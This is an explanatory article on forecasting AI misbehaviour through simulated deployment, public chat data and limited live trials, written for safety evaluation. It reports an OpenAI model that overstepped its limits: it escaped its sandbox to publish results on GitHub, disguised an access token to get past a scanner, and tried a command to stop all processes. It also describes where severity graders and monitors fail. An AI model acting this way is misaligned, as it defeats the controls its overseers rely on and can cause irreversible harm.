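An agent that edits files and sends network requests cannot safely repeat its work on live systems, because it might do the very damage that the test should forecast. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The model that imitated the tools, GPT-5.4, had four aids:

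- the original session, so that the same request could get the same reply;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the imitator could run commands;
- a database of requests and replies from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge, also GPT-5.4, the real and simulated continuations of each session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the imitator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

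A convincing simulation can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. To check for this, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model and got rates close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not its actual rates in deployment.

OpenAI used an earlier version of this simulation before releasing GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways. For example, it ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, 0.01% of each model's results reached 3, and none reached 4.

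These figures depend on the program that rates severity. To test how that program would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each known kind from the program's instructions and had it rate examples of that kind again. It still rated 95% of the cases that deserved a 3 as 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them as 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so they might have missed many serious cases of a new kind.

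### How use changes after a release

If users discover that a new model can manage a whole project, they may give it jobs that don't appear in its predecessor's conversations. The predecessor also wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, whereas in real use the new model has to build on its own replies, including its mistakes. The simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show how that reply would affect the next user message or lead to further mistakes.

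Comparing old and new conversations measures much of this effect for GPT-5.4, because the new ones contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies and its users' reactions. Using old conversations instead changed the estimated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

This is good evidence that simulated deployment can forecast behaviour after a modest upgrade, over a short period. The real conversations came from the second and third weeks after the release, when many users had probably not yet changed their habits. Williams and colleagues warn that the result does not extend to a model with substantially new abilities or tools. They also found that rates often varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this.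 They suggest using only the most recent conversations.

Another limitation is that Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If it fails to detect some kind of deception, that deception would be missing from both the forecast and the outcome, and the two would still agree. The grader was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI also chose the behaviours and owned the data.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessments initially focus on training and internal use, so they do not independently repeat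 the forecasting study.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from the public data also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

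*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. For 95% of the forecasts, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the real one. The old conversations even revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use.

The forecasts were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as promising to work in the background. Error factors for six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

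Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which may reveal whether it meant to deceive. Without access to this reasoning, the average error factor rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged the replies, and they acknowledge that it may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. For 11 of the models, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, which uses invented scenarios to look for more serious misbehaviour. Both methods may mostly measure the same everyday faults, such as inventing facts, so the match does not show that ordinary chats can predict rare, dangerous acts. No one has checked the forecasts for the other companies'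 models against those companies' private data.

### A failure that replay would probably have missed

In 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several failures that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted the result. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

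In another case, the model was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its code because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program join them when it ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A check that looked at each step separately could have approved every one.

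OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reads each whole session and can stop it. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily try the same thing in each replay. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

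Replaying older models' sessions would probably not have predicted the escape to GitHub. Those models gave up early, so their sessions contain nothing comparable to an hour of attacks on the sandbox. Nobody knew about the weakness either, so a model imitating the sandbox would have had to guess whether an attack worked. A replay might still have given a useful warning by showing the new model trying to escape.

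### Limited live use

In live use, people and other systems react as they really do, and a session can last for days. But live use produces fewer cases than a simulation. If 100 employees each gave a model ten tasks a day, they would need 120 days to match the 120,000 sessions in OpenAI's study of coding agents. A short trial is therefore better at revealing unexpected kinds of failure than at measuring how rare they are.

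It can also do irreversible harm. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The consequences were mild, but an agent able to publish a training method could also publish a password. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

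The risk of a live trial depends on what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by employees, and release to outside users, with a safety review before each move. After the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also monitors all internal use that involves tools. The parcel firm could likewise start with five vans and a dispatcher who can overrule any route, so that a bad change would affect five routes instead of the whole fleet's.

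In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model after the July failures and publishing the details, but objects to relying on monitors to catch a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions. He argues that gradual deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they only patch each new failure. OpenAI went beyond patching by also training the model to keep to its instructions. But a small replay of known incidents cannot show whether that training removed the tendency to get around restrictions or only the familiar examples of it.
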